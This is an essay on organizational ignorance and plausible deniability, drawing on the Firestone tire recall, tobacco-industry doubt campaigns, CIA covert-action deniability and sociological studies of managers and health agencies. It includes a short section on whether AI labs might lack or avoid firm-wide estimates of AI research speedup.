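# Organizational ignorance and plausible deniability in corporations, and the case of AI research speedup

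## What it means for a company not to know

Organizational ignorance is a lack of knowledge in a company, agency or other body as a whole. The members may together know everything the organization is missing, without anyone having put it together. Sociologists, management scholars, philosophers and lawyers study organizational ignorance partly because it can protect people, since a director who did not know of a harm is harder to blame for it. Plausible deniability is an arrangement that lets a leader credibly say they did not know. A company can be ignorant without anyone benefiting, and a leader who denies knowing something may have known it all along.

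Ford is an example. In August 2000 the tire maker Bridgestone/Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires, of which about 6.5 million were still on the road, many of them on Ford Explorers. Within days Ford released documents and its own computer analysis, in which some of the recalled tires had injury rates up to 100 times those of tires outside the recall. Ford also said that the tire maker had never notified it of the problem, according to Automotive Fleet's *Ford Claims Bridgestone/Firestone Was Aware of Flaw in Its Tires by 1997* (2000). Yet Sue Bailey, who headed the federal road-safety regulator, told the U.S. Senate that people had filed claims and several lawsuits against both companies before her agency saw any trend. The transportation secretary said that both companies had encountered problems in Saudi Arabia and other countries. So some people at Ford had claims and court papers while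 the company could say that its supplier had never warned it. Neither official's statement establishes how much Ford's leaders had pieced together.

Firestone is harder to classify. The consumer group Public Citizen published an index of internal documents, including 1996 graphs of light-truck tire claims by damage pattern, a January 1997 claims analysis, and a September 1999 memo on tires with separated belts that customers in different regions had returned. Ford concluded that Firestone knew of the flaw by 1997. Whether it did depends on whether a company knows something when one employee knows it, when its files together imply it even if no one has read them together, or only when someone has told its leadership.

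American criminal law has rules for the first two situations. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision, courts may treat what a corporation's agents know as the corporation's own knowledge, so one informed employee is enough. But a University of Chicago law review article, *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, points out that managers could get around this rule by dividing the staff into separate units so that no individual had full knowledge of an illegal act. In 1987 a federal appeals court partly closed this gap in a case against the Bank of New England. It approved a jury instruction to add up what separate employees knew and treat the total as the bank's own knowledge. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes that it has appeared only sporadically in the case law.

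Neither rule depends on what the company's leaders knew. For many purposes their knowledge is what matters, because only someone with authority can order a recall. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019), argues that critics of the law have missed a distinction between information and knowledge. A drawer of claim forms is information, but no one would naturally say that the company knows its tires are failing until someone has taken a further step, such as counting the claims, comparing them or sending a memo to the right person.

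In *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting*, the philosopher Säde Hormio imagines a spy ring in which one spy knows the target, another the method, and a third the time and place. The person who recruited them is in a coma. Together the spies can carry out the assignment. Hormio argues that the ring knows how to do the job but not what the job is, and that group knowledge therefore comes in degrees. Knowledge this fragmented is fragile, because losing one member destroys it. Companies are often in a similar position and can run a process for years without anyone in them knowing all of it.

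### Hiding, denying and not knowing

Four situations look alike from outside a company. The company may know something and hide it (secrecy) or refuse to admit it (denial). It may also create ignorance among others, such as customers or regulators, or among its own leaders or staff. *Organised ignorance* (Knudsen, Pors and Bakken, 2023) makes the same main distinction, between actors who hide knowledge to keep others ignorant and actors who strive to stay ignorant themselves, for instance to avoid liability.

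More than one of these categories can apply within a single firm. Hormio imagines a company that makes toasters with loose wires. A conscientious middle manager asks for the safety results. The top managers know about the faults but fear the cost of a recall, so they tell her there are none, and her sales team sells the toasters in good faith. The top managers are in denial in the sense given above, and the people below them are ignorant as a result. In most cases that concern plausible deniability, people lower in the firm know about the problem and those at the top do not.

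The literature also distinguishes kinds of ignorance by motive. Strategic ignorance is not knowing, or appearing not to know, in a way that brings an advantage, such as escaping liability. Wilful ignorance is avoiding information that one could and perhaps should obtain, with or without a plan. Hormio describes an acquaintance at a multinational who asked, half in jest, never to hear anything bad about the company because she wanted to go on working there. Structural ignorance is a lack of knowledge that results unintentionally from how an organization divides its work and reporting. Sociologists dispute how far each of these explains what happens in real firms. One gap in knowledge can also have more than one source; for example, a division of labor that began innocently may survive because somebody finds it convenient.

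### Agnotology and the tobacco companies

Agnotology is the study of how ignorance is made and maintained. The historian Robert Proctor introduced the term, which the linguist Iain Boal coined at his request in 1992. Some writers define it narrowly. The public-health scholar Simon Chapman (2025), in a post titled *Agnotology*, ties it to deliberate deception. *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger 2008), the book that made the word familiar, covers neglect and unquestioned tradition as well as secrecy and suppression. One of its subjects is "knowledge that could have been but wasn't, or should be but isn't." The wider sense is more useful for studying companies because much of their ignorance involves no lie.

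Proctor distinguishes three kinds of ignorance. The first is a native state, which exists before anyone has looked and which scientists treat as a reason to investigate. The second is a lost realm, or selective choice. People who study one thing leave others alone, and what they leave alone can be lost. For example, European traders brought home quinine and the potato but not the plants that women in the colonies used to end pregnancies, and Proctor allows that perhaps nobody ever decided to ignore those plants. The third is a strategic ploy, which somebody actively creates.

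His main example of the third kind is the tobacco industry. By the early 1950s evidence was mounting that cigarettes killed tens of thousands of people a year, and the manufacturers campaigned to persuade the public that nobody had proved it. In 1954 they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it with full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers (Proctor 2008). The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, very little of it about smoking. It was useful to the industry because it let manufacturers say they were studying the problem. The industry's Tobacco Institute sent hundreds of thousands of physicians a newsletter that offered other causes of lung cancer, from viruses to the feather mites of pet birds. An internal memo at the manufacturer Brown & Williamson read, "Doubt is our product." In 1966 fewer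 than half of the adults in a Harris poll regarded smoking as a major cause of lung cancer.

In court the tobacco companies argued both that everyone had always known the dangers, so smokers had only themselves to blame, and that science had never established them, so there had been nothing to warn about. The second argument required the companies to claim ignorance, and Proctor is clear that they feigned it. They used secrecy and denial to keep others ignorant, so tobacco is poor evidence that companies can keep themselves from knowing. If anything it suggests the opposite, since people inside the companies understood the hazard and wrote about it in memos that later discredited the industry's story.

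Ignorance inside a firm doesn't fit neatly into Proctor's scheme. It most resembles his second kind, selective choice, and he concedes that the boundary between deliberate and inadvertent neglect is not always clear. He also describes how ignorance can be made passively, by leaving a subject unfunded. American military funders supported carbon-14 research heavily because of its connection with nuclear work, while oxygen isotope analysis languished without anyone having to suppress it. A company that never pays for a certain measurement can stay ignorant in the same way, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it had other priorities or did not want the answer.

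### Plausible deniability

The phrase "plausible deniability" comes from American covert action. In June 1948, National Security Council directive NSC 10/2 told the CIA to plan secret operations so that, if they were exposed, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them," according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*. The aim was to keep foreign governments uncertain about who was responsible, while the officials in charge knew everything.

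In 1975, a U.S. Senate select committee under Senator Frank Church, after hearing more than 75 witnesses about plots to assassinate foreign leaders, concluded that officials had stretched the doctrine of plausible deniability to shield their own superiors from knowledge, and so from responsibility. The committee's chapter on the doctrine, *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, explains how this worked. Subordinates did not fully inform their superiors. Both sides used euphemisms, so a president could convey a wish or receive a report without anything being stated explicitly. Committees that reviewed covert action served as "circuit breakers" that kept the subject out of the Oval Office.

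The senators thought the internal version absurd. Leaders had to be kept from the truth so that they could deny it, but they also had to learn enough from hints to understand what was going on. This was likely to cause misunderstandings, and the committee found many. In Chile in 1970, the CIA was encouraging a military coup. Henry Kissinger and his deputy Alexander Haig testified that the White House had called off the effort on October 15 and heard nothing about it afterwards, but CIA officials testified that they had continued with the White House's knowledge. On the morning of October 19, CIA headquarters received a cable with a plan that began with kidnapping the Chilean army's commander, General René Schneider. The CIA's Thomas Karamessines met Haig that afternoon, according to Karamessines's calendar. Haig remembered neither the meeting nor the plan. Three days later, Schneider was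 shot while resisting a kidnap attempt, and he died of his wounds.

The committee could not establish who was right. It also could not tell, across the plots as a whole, whether officials had acted without authority or presidents had given orders that the system had since obscured. Plausible deniability creates this difficulty whenever it works, because it leaves the same record whether or not the leader knew. The committee dealt with this by holding each president ultimately responsible for his subordinates' activities, whatever he had known.

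Companies can use the same methods as the CIA, but they normally have neither a written directive calling for deniability nor secrecy laws to protect it, and the CIA had both.

### Three ways for knowledge to go missing

Compartmentalization means dividing work and information so that each unit sees only its own part. Some of it is unavoidable, because no large organization could function if everyone had to know everything. It also protects secret work, as in Hormio's example of a spy who is caught by the police but cannot give away the plan. Diamantis observes that where one informed employee can make the whole company liable, the company also has an incentive to keep its employees from learning too much. He adds that today's largest firms do not have to try, because information scatters in operations of that size unless they work to hold it together. Scattered knowledge alone is therefore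 weak evidence that a company meant to keep its employees ignorant.

Unaggregated data are records kept in separate places that nobody combines into the figure that would matter. The tire case shows how much combining records can change. At the end of 1999, the safety regulator had 46 reports, spread over nine years, about a line of some 47 million tires, and its staff saw no reason to open an investigation. After a Houston television station's report in February 2000 brought other victims forward, the agency began actively collecting cases, and by the end of August it had 1,400 complaints, with reports of 88 deaths. It had not previously known about most of the deaths and crashes. Bridgestone/Firestone decided on the recall after seeing high claims rates on some of its tires, CBS News reported. Even then there was no agreed rate at which claims should trigger an investigation, and Congress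 passed a law requiring the regulator to develop a uniform system for gathering them. General Motors' faulty ignition switch later became the better-known case of records that nobody combined.

Unwritten practice is a way of working that people pass on by word of mouth, without a record. Much of it is harmless. Hormio notes that routines often contain knowledge that an organization discovers only after losing it, for example when the people who had it retire. But a spoken rule leaves nothing for an investigator to find, and even the participants can be unsure what it was. At a meeting in August 1962, somebody raised the killing of Cuban leaders, and the CIA's director, John McCone, objected. By his own account, he objected to the idea itself, but the Church Committee found that William Harvey, the officer who dealt with the matter, may have been unsure whether McCone opposed assassination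 or only opposed putting it in writing.

### Research speedup as something a company might not know

Research speedup may be a recent example of this kind of ignorance. AI companies now use their own systems to help with research, and research speedup is how many times faster a lab's AI research progresses with that help than it would without it. If a lab achieves in one year what would otherwise have taken two, its research speedup is 2. Research speedup differs from automation share, which is the fraction of research work that AI does or leads. Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI, including 25 hours of coding, and AI then does 80 percent of the coding instantly. The project now takes 80 hours, so the speedup is 100 divided by 80, or 1.25.

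A firm-wide estimate is a single figure or range, known to a company's leadership, for how much AI speeds up the whole company's research. A lab could lack one even if it has most of the information needed to make it. Individual researchers may have a fair idea of how much time they save, and usage logs and project schedules may give some indication of the total, without anyone having calculated an overall estimate and reported it to leadership.

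A lab might not want to estimate how much AI speeds up its research. If it has promised stricter safeguards once the speedup passes some point, it could have to act on that promise after putting a figure on paper. A high figure could also attract regulators or lead a rival to move faster. But labs have ordinary reasons to want the estimate too, such as deciding how to divide their money between researchers and computers. The claim that any lab avoids the estimate on purpose is a hypothesis. A lab may lack one because the speedup is hard to measure, since nobody can observe how the same year would have gone without AI.

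## Sociological explanations: planned, structural and everyday ignorance

Sociologists explain gaps in an organization's knowledge in three main ways. Some treat ignorance as an asset that powerful people maintain because it protects them. Others trace it to the division of work, which can leave everyone uninformed even if they all act in good faith. A third group looks at ordinary employees who avoid a question because they sense that the answer would cause trouble. These explanations suggest different remedies. Punishing executives may deter people who plan to stay ignorant, but it won't help a company whose departments have no way of comparing what they know.

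### Ignorance as an asset

The sociologist Linsey McGoey says she introduced the phrase "strategic ignorance" to her field in 2007. In an interview with New Humanist, she defined it as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. Behavioral economists and psychologists tend to use the phrase for an individual's avoidance of uncomfortable facts. McGoey also applies it to groups and institutions, some of which have enough standing to make avoidance look reasonable.

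McGoey (2012), in *The logic of strategic ignorance*, argues that ignorance helps people and institutions to command resources, deny liability after a crisis and assert expertise when outcomes are unpredictable. She developed the argument from the American licensing of the antibiotic Ketek, in which doctors, regulators and manufacturers each tried to claim that they knew the least. Her doctoral thesis, *The value of ignorance* (2007), helps to explain the less obvious link with expertise. Uncertainty creates a demand for somebody to resolve it, which often strengthens the authority of the people who first insisted that the matter was uncertain.

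The thesis is about Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and a class of antidepressants that includes Prozac and Seroxat. McGoey also describes the case in a 2008 article for an LSE magazine, *Risk&Regulation*. British regulators had licensed these drugs years earlier, so new evidence against them would also be evidence of an old mistake. In 2003 and 2004 an expert group at the agency re-analyzed trial data and found that doses above 20 milligrams a day worked no better against depression than 20 milligrams. The data had been available to the agency for more than ten years. Almost 20,000 people in the UK were taking the higher doses, which raised their risk of side effects.

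According to Richard Brook, a member of the group and at one time chief executive of the mental health charity Mind, the group chose not to publish the finding. When he said he intended to publish it, the agency wrote to him that disclosing commercially protected data was punishable by up to two years in prison. He resigned in protest, and the agency later sent doctors a notice about the dosage.

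McGoey finds three strategies in the agency's conduct. In liminal ignorance, a body leaves the public unsure what its confidential committees already know. In factual ignorance, it cites the many conflicting findings as a reason to do nothing. In defensive ignorance, it responds passively to new evidence and blames the difficulty of interpreting it. The case supports her argument best from the moment Brook tried to publish, because the agency then acted to keep a particular finding from the public. But its experts already knew the finding by then, so this was secrecy rather than ignorance. The ten years in which nobody re-analyzed the data are closer to real ignorance, but that may have happened simply because it was no one's job to look.

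She interprets the agency's record on prosecutions in a similar way. A 1998 memo at GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of Seroxat, concerned two trials of the drug in adolescents. Its author wrote that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trials had not shown the drug to work, and that the company would not submit the data to regulators. British law requires companies to submit all trial data relevant to a licensed drug's safety. The agency investigated for four years and announced in March 2008 that it could not prosecute, because its lawyers had advised that the 1968 Medicines Act was too unclear. It had never prosecuted any company for withholding trial data.

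McGoey suggests that a prosecution might have exposed the agency's own errors. It could also have damaged relations with the drug industry, which had paid the full cost of licensing since 1989. The legal advice is an adequate reason for not prosecuting in 2008, but the agency's delay in discovering that it could not enforce the law is harder to explain. McGoey does not claim that officials planned this. She thinks such strategies may be unconscious, and can develop because outside pressures make it useful for an agency not to process damaging information.

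Ignorance can also benefit junior staff. *Concerted Ignorance* (Katz, 1979) examines how people in large organizations set up and maintain cover-ups. Katz argued that employees negotiate what is expected of them, and are not passive and deferential as usually pictured. A central issue in this negotiation is how much co-workers will know about each other's performance. Managers, for example, disguise firings as resignations and resignations as firings, and employees take embarrassing revelations to outsiders, such as a spouse, who can hear them without harm. Katz thought that more staff turnover would make strategic ignorance less likely, presumably because newcomers are not party to the old understandings.

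An earlier article, *Cover-Up and Collective Integrity*, describes how such arrangements begin. Outside authorities often accept that an organization will shield its members and not enforce every external rule on them. Members can then drift from the accepted uses of this protection into covering up wrongdoing.

People seldom admit that they stay ignorant for protection, and a company's lawyers would be unlikely to put it in writing. But the researcher Elise Lobedez found that the activists she studied in the French yellow vest movement shared a motto, which Knudsen and colleagues quote: "You can't report to the police or leak information you don't know."

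### Ignorance as a product of structure

Some ignorance in organizations is useful and harms no one, as the sociologists Wilbert Moore and Melvin Tumin argued in a 1949 article on the social functions of ignorance. Hormio draws on their argument to explain why bureaucracies give people narrow roles. Officials work more smoothly if they don't know irrelevant personal facts about the people they deal with. But they also need some informal contact, so a bureaucracy has to balance the two.

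Hormio is more concerned with harmful ignorance that nobody set out to create. She takes from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg the idea of coverage, which means relying on other people to make the relevant discoveries and pass them on. A salesperson relies on the safety department in this way, and may reasonably take its silence as a sign that the products are safe. But if the safety department assumes that the factory tests its own products, and the factory assumes that the safety department does, nobody tests them and the silence is no evidence of safety.

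In another version of Hormio's toaster example, no manager lies. The company switches to a cheaper factory shortly before its busiest season, and the factory rushes the work. The sales representative doesn't know about the loose wires, and the retail chain's buyer relies on what she says. Customers end up with sparking toasters although everyone in the chain has said what they believed to be true. Training can have a similar effect. If a company's checklist for brand managers omits working conditions at suppliers, the managers will tend to regard the subject as outside their job.

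Hormio argues that a company may not be to blame for harm that results from its fragmented information, but that it should then examine its own design and is negligent if it doesn't.

Some structural gaps persist because the knowledge is hard to transfer. John Downer, writing in the same LSE magazine as McGoey, discusses the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA had about 1,400 compliance documents to review when it certified the DC-10 airliner in 1971, and 3,069 for the MD-11 in 1990. It coped by delegating the work to the manufacturers' own senior engineers. By 1992 its two main branches had 1,287 of these delegates and only 117 certification staff, and government auditors concluded that the delegates carried out 90 to 95 percent of regulatory activities.

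Downer argues that more money would not solve the problem, because only the people who design and build a complex system know it well enough to judge it. Even a test of whether an engine can survive hitting a bird depends on many small judgments, such as how closely a bird fired from a cannon at a brand-new engine resembles a real collision. A regulator in this position lacks knowledge that the companies it regulates have, even if nobody hides anything. Its ignorance can still be convenient. In 1990 a senior FAA official told a safety conference that the agency could not guarantee aviation safety and responsibility rested with the manufacturers and airlines.

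Even an attempt to gather knowledge can produce structural ignorance. Knudsen and colleagues summarize a study by Betina Riis Asplin of a Norwegian health project that wanted patients to help redesign services. Its organizers turned this aim into the concept of a "missing patient voice." As more participants took up the concept, they ended up ignoring what the patients said.

Structure can also affect how people treat a risk they already know about. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, called one such process the normalization of deviance. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer, 2022) summarizes it as departures from the rules coming to seem normal over time. People may know the risks and still depart from the procedures meant to reduce them. A search for suppressed documents would find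 none in such a case.

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan also questioned the "amoral calculator" model, which assumes that organizations break rules because they have calculated that they will benefit. She grants that the model may fit many decisions. But researchers had produced little evidence about how organizations make such decisions, so a policy of deterring them with penalties rested on an untested assumption. The same objection applies to accounts of strategic ignorance that infer a plan from the fact that somebody benefited.

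### Ignorance as everyday avoidance

Alvesson and colleagues study wilful ignorance among people at work. They exclude fraud and deception, including the tobacco industry's campaign, and anything a person in a given job could not be expected to know. Their subject still covers a large part of ordinary working life, from pointless procedures to bullying and discrimination.

Their model has two scales. The first is how strongly a person or group wants not to know, and the second is how hard the matter is to find out, or how hard people believe it to be. Combining the scales gives four situations.

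In a transformable situation, the wish to stay ignorant is weak and the facts are within reach. Alvesson and colleagues cite a study of a school whose principal may have doubted some of the teachers but never visited their classrooms to check. A new principal did visit them. In an ambiguous situation, people have no strong wish to avoid the subject, but the facts are hard to understand. For example, a junior trader selling housing-related securities around the time of the 2008 financial crisis would have needed advanced mathematics to understand them.

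A senior partner at the same bank could have found out much more easily, but might have had a strong motive not to. Alvesson and colleagues call this a defensive situation. In a reified situation, the motive not to know is strong and the facts are also hard to get, so each obstacle reinforces the other. Taboos are an example, and usually only something drastic, such as fear of formal sanctions, breaks them.

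In the model, four drivers move people between these situations. The first is institutional pressure, such as a profession's expectation that members will not discuss a colleague's misconduct. The second is the organization's norms. Some workplaces welcome questions, but in others newcomers soon learn not to ask. Employees who see only a small part of the business may also assume that senior managers know best. The third is individual motives. Someone who never quite finds out about a problem can keep a good opinion of themselves and avoid the guilt they might feel if they knew and did nothing.

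The fourth driver is limited access to information, which can result from secrecy and cover-ups but also from complexity. At one pharmaceutical firm that had failed to produce any patents, the people involved blamed bad management, a failed strategy, too many experienced recruits, too many old-timers and a culture of comfort. When a serious inquiry is likely to produce so many different explanations, people have little reason to start one.

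Alvesson and colleagues use the experience of Tristan Harris, a design ethicist who worked at Google between 2011 and 2015, to show how a situation can change. While on the Gmail team, Harris noticed that nobody was trying to make email less addictive. He wrote a presentation arguing that Google had a moral responsibility for how its designs affected two billion people, and sent it to 15 or 20 colleagues. The next day about 400 people had it open at the same time. He later heard that the subject had come up in three separate meetings with Google's chief executive, Larry Page, that day, but nothing happened afterwards.

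Alvesson and colleagues interpret this as a move from an ambiguous situation to a defensive one. At first, employees were willing to think about addiction but found it hard to know much about. After the presentation made the problem easier to see, they wanted more to avoid it. They took top management's silence as a sign that the subject was unwelcome. If Page or another senior figure had shown interest, the rest of the company would most likely have followed.

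They concede that this is somewhat speculative, since they were not there and rely on what Harris said in the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*. They also deliberately leave out the profit motive, which is a large omission because the company sells advertising and earns money from the attention that addictive products hold. McGoey's explanation would start with the profit motive, and nothing in Harris's account rules that explanation out.

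People may avoid the same subject for different reasons. Ursula Plesner and Lise Justesen studied a flagship digitalization project that had failed to deliver the promised savings and better services. Knudsen and colleagues report that almost everyone involved helped to deny the failure, although they had different purposes and had not agreed to do so. An investigator would therefore not find one person who had decided to keep the failure quiet.

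### Necessary ignorance and selective gaps

A critic could object that most of this needs no special explanation. Large organizations produce more information than anyone can absorb, so people have to ignore most of it to do their jobs. Alvesson and colleagues agree that some wilful ignorance is inevitable and even beneficial, and that no clear line separates the useful kind from the harmful. Finding out that a manager never read a damaging report therefore reveals little, because the manager probably left many harmless reports unread too.

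Limited attention explains why an organization has gaps in its knowledge, but not which things it misses. If people missed things only because they had too much to read, they would miss good news about as often as bad. Overload therefore can't explain a company whose executives hear promptly about every favorable test result and never about an unfavorable one.

People pay attention to what their organization rewards, however, so a company devoted to sales may neglect a whole subject, such as working conditions at its suppliers, without anyone wanting to avoid it. It is more suspicious when a company treats good and bad news about the same subject differently.

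### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations imply different answers to four questions an investigator could ask about a gap. The answers below are inferences from the theories, and real cases will be less clear-cut.

| Question | Ignorance as an asset | Ignorance from structure | Everyday avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | People who would face blame or lose authority if the facts came out | Often nobody, and the gap may hurt leaders too | Individuals at any level, who gain comfort, self-respect or an easier career |
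| Does the gap survive a clear warning? | Yes, or it returns in another form | No, if the warning reaches someone who can change how people report | Often, if senior people stay silent |
| Which information fails to get through? | Facts that would create liability | Anything that has to cross between units, including good news | Anything awkward, including matters with no legal consequences |
| What happens when someone offers to combine the data? | Leaders refuse, restrict access or punish the person | Leaders accept if the cost is reasonable | People put it off until somebody with authority asks for it |

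Asking who gains is the weakest test, because almost any gap in knowledge will be convenient for somebody, and that person may have had no part in creating it. Warnings are more informative, but a structure that loses information can lose warnings too, so it matters who received the warning and whether that person had the power to act. If a gap remains after the same responsible manager has been warned several times, it is hard to attribute to the organization's structure.

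If bad news is blocked while other news reaches senior management, that counts against a purely structural explanation. It is less useful for distinguishing planned from everyday ignorance, because bad news is unpleasant to hear whether or not it creates liability. Planned ignorance becomes more likely if embarrassing facts reach senior management but legally dangerous ones do not.

An offer to combine or publish the data is probably the best test of which explanation applies, because somebody has to respond to it. Brook was threatened with prosecution, which fits a planned explanation, and Harris was met with silence, which fits everyday avoidance. Neither response is conclusive. The letter to Brook relied on a law protecting commercial data, and one could call its use selective only after learning whether the agency enforced that law as strictly when the data were favorable.

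A refusal can also have an honest reason. In the 2000s two British bodies, the Financial Services Authority and the Financial Ombudsman Service, each held data on complaints against individual financial firms but were reluctant to share it even with each other. Sharon Gilad, in the same issue of the LSE magazine, explains that the totals would be hard to interpret because a firm may attract many complaints either because it treats customers badly or because its customers trust it to listen. Difficulty of interpretation is also the excuse that McGoey calls defensive ignorance, so an investigator has to judge whether the difficulty is real. Alvesson and colleagues warn that people may exaggerate such obstacles to justify their lack of interest.

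McGoey's explanation is the hardest to refute. If a strategy need not be conscious, any gap in knowledge that helps an organization can count as strategic, and evidence about what people intended can't show otherwise. She also told New Humanist that the most successful examples can never be detected. The tests in the table can therefore detect planned ignorance only when somebody had to defend it, and a company that has never been asked for the combined figure will pass them all.

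Researchers have looked for evidence that does not depend on people admitting their motives. Meghan Van Portfliet and Mahaut Fanchini, in *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations*, propose studying objects that pass between parties, such as contracts, because each party only partly understands them. In a company, a reporting template might be such an object. Its successive versions would show whether and when someone removed a question, although they might not show why.

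The right explanation for a gap in knowledge can also change over time. McGoey describes how single acts of ignoring, which she calls micro-ignorance, build up into blind spots across a whole society, or macro-ignorance. Her example is the British prime minister Tony Blair, who she says pressed the attorney general to halt an investigation into bribery at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. The decision was deliberate, but in her view it also supported a general belief that Western governments are less corrupt than others, which many people now hold without having avoided any information themselves.

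## Studies inside organizations: what managers avoid learning

The theories of planned, structural and everyday ignorance all include claims about how managers behave. A few researchers have watched managers at work, interviewed them or read what they wrote at the time.

### Vague orders and guilty knowledge

In the 1980s the sociologist Robert Jackall studied upper-middle managers in American corporations, mainly at a large chemical company owned by a conglomerate, a large textile company and a public relations firm. He wanted to know how bureaucracy shapes people's sense of right and wrong, so he looked for the moral rules managers worked by, whatever the company's code of ethics said.

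One such rule, Jackall reported in *Moral mazes* (1988), was to push details down to subordinates. This frees bosses from tedious work and the constant interruptions that middle managers put up with. It also preserves their right to declare that somebody has made a mistake. If a plan fails, a boss who asked only for a result can blame whoever chose the steps, rather than share the responsibility for having specified them.

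Pushing details down also spares superiors what Jackall calls "guilty knowledge." He describes a boss who asks a subordinate for his best thinking on a problem. Each time the subordinate reports back, the boss tells him he can do better, until the subordinate has worked out every detail of a solution the boss had in mind from the start. The boss gets the result he wanted without learning exactly what will be sacrificed or who will be hurt.

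CIA officials and presidents had communicated in a similar way, but Jackall's managers needed only an ordinary hierarchy to do it. In that setting the practice is hard to identify, because a boss may also be vague for good reasons, such as the subordinate knowing the problem better. The difference is whether the boss already has a solution in mind, which an outsider can rarely tell. Later laboratory experiments tested whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it.

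Laroche and Jackall discussed the book in a 2006 interview for a management journal. Jackall said that big corporations have no system for tracking credit or blame, which fall on whoever happens to be in place when something good or bad occurs. Bosses also expect immediate results. Under these conditions, he said, even well-meaning people lose track of things. He applied this to the energy company Enron, where he thought anyone with inside knowledge "either knew or should have known" that something was terribly wrong. His phrase leaves open whether they knew, and he had not done fieldwork there.

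Jackall's evidence has two limits that matter for plausible deniability. In *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009), he mentions that he gathered material in 36 other corporations, all of which eventually denied him full access. Companies with more to hide had more reason to refuse, so the ones he studied closely may have been unusually open. He also concentrated on managers below the top, so his account is better evidence of what subordinates think their bosses want to avoid than of what chief executives intend.

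### Information that changes nothing

Jackall's bosses avoid receiving the details. In other organizations the information is on file and still has no effect.

Heimer (2012), in *Inert facts and the illusion of knowledge*, used ethnographic observation to study HIV clinics, which are highly regulated and must document a great deal. She argues that people keep awkward knowledge inert by sequestering it, often under regulatory paperwork or a document that describes the clinic's routines. The paperwork deflects questions because it gives the impression that the clinic already knows the answer.

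The other way is what Heimer calls distributed ignorance. People use the division of labor and the boundaries between organizations as pretexts for keeping key facts apart, so nobody has to see the pattern those facts would form. From outside, this would look the same as structural ignorance, which nobody intends, and telling the two apart would require at least spending time in the clinic.

Heimer and Gazley (2012), in *Performing Regulation*, studied inspections using data from five HIV clinics. Staff prepared careful performances for the inspectors, as one would expect if compliance were only for show, but some visits turned into cooperative discussions in which inspectors and staff worked through the details together. Face-to-face questions may therefore bring out information that would go unused in a written report.

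Managers can announce a project and then never ask how it went. Schaefer (2019), in *Wilful Managerial Ignorance, Symbolic Work and Decoupling*, studied three managers who were trying to manage creativity. They had clear visions of how to do it, but their own practices contradicted them. They kept these visions even when they met contrary information or could easily have collected some. Schaefer concluded that they deliberately avoided information that might have forced them to change.

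Schaefer calls the managers' continual separation of talk from practice "symbolic work." They occasionally signaled to themselves and others that they cared about creativity and were therefore good leaders. His earlier doctoral thesis, *Managerial Ignorance*, suggested that ignorance of this kind protects both a manager's outward image and self-image. Three managers are a very small sample, and "deliberately" is his interpretation of the mismatch between their words and actions. But the motive he proposes is ordinary and can be explained without any harm or legal liability.

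The most detailed study of unused information is about Sweden's Public Comparisons, a system of annual reports that everyone involved praised. A government health agency and the association of local authorities compiled the reports, which from 2008 included each region's results in one chronic-care specialty. The regional governments, called county councils, were supposed to use them to see where their care was worse than elsewhere and improve it.

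In *Explaining Ignoring* (2021), Essén, Knudsen and Alvesson followed the specialty's data from 2008 to 2015. They conducted more than 80 interviews with medical specialists, council employees and the team that compiled the reports, and observed more than 90 professional meetings. They found no case of anyone acting on the results.

The results did give people reasons to act. Even as outsiders, the researchers could see signs that some regions might be overusing expensive biological drugs or using them ineffectively. One council had a specialist interpret its figures on a form. The figures showed high prescription levels and small improvements in health, but she used the form to justify them. She told the interviewer that nobody could expect her to start "bossing around my colleagues."

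When asked why they had not responded, people mostly said it was somebody else's job. The compilers named the councils and the specialists as the intended users. The council employees said only the specialists could judge the data, and the specialists said the councils were the natural ones to act. Others thought it would be disrespectful to interfere in their colleagues' work.

The interviewers then asked whether anybody used the reports. Many people answered that somebody might find them useful in the future. Some also saw the system as protection. The specialists helped choose which variables it covered, and feared that the authorities would introduce more intrusive inspections if the system ended.

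Each group in the chain had to complete its own task and pass the result on, but none was responsible for checking whether the reports had any effect. Meanwhile, foreign health agencies came to Sweden to learn how it had built a system that doctors accepted.

Unlike in Heimer's clinics, where people kept the facts apart, somebody in Sweden had already combined the data and put them online. Essén and colleagues conclude that the data could be ignored because the people, rather than the facts, were dispersed. Combining scattered records, then, produces a figure but does not make anyone responsible for responding to it. Ebbevi, Essén and Stevenson (2024) found much the same with a digital tool meant to help health care staff learn from data. Its intended users had seven different justifications for not engaging with it, which together resulted in collective passivity.

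Most people interviewed in the Swedish study had not thought of the lack of use as a problem until the interviewer raised it, and they offered further reasons when the interviewer questioned their first ones. Their explanations are therefore better evidence of which excuses seemed respectable in Swedish health care than of what they had been thinking over the previous eight years. Essén and colleagues accept that the reasons may be after-the-fact rationalizations, but argue that having them available helps people go on ignoring the data.

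### The Macchiarini case

Few people in the Swedish study pushed for an answer about what the data meant. At Karolinska, a prestigious medical university in Sweden with an adjoining hospital, however, critics kept raising concerns for years while patients suffered and died. In November 2010 Karolinska recruited Paolo Macchiarini, a surgeon famous for replacing patients' windpipes with plastic tubes. Between 2010 and 2015, warnings about his research and operations reached managers at five levels. Karolinska fired him in 2016, after Vanity Fair and Swedish public television reported on the case.

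Essén and Alvesson (2026), in *Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work*, studied how the managers kept dismissing the warnings for so long. They used 23 interviews with 17 people and 5,793 pages of documents, including emails, external reviews, books and the files of a criminal investigation. In 2022 they also obtained recordings of 44 witness hearings, some with managers who had refused to be interviewed.

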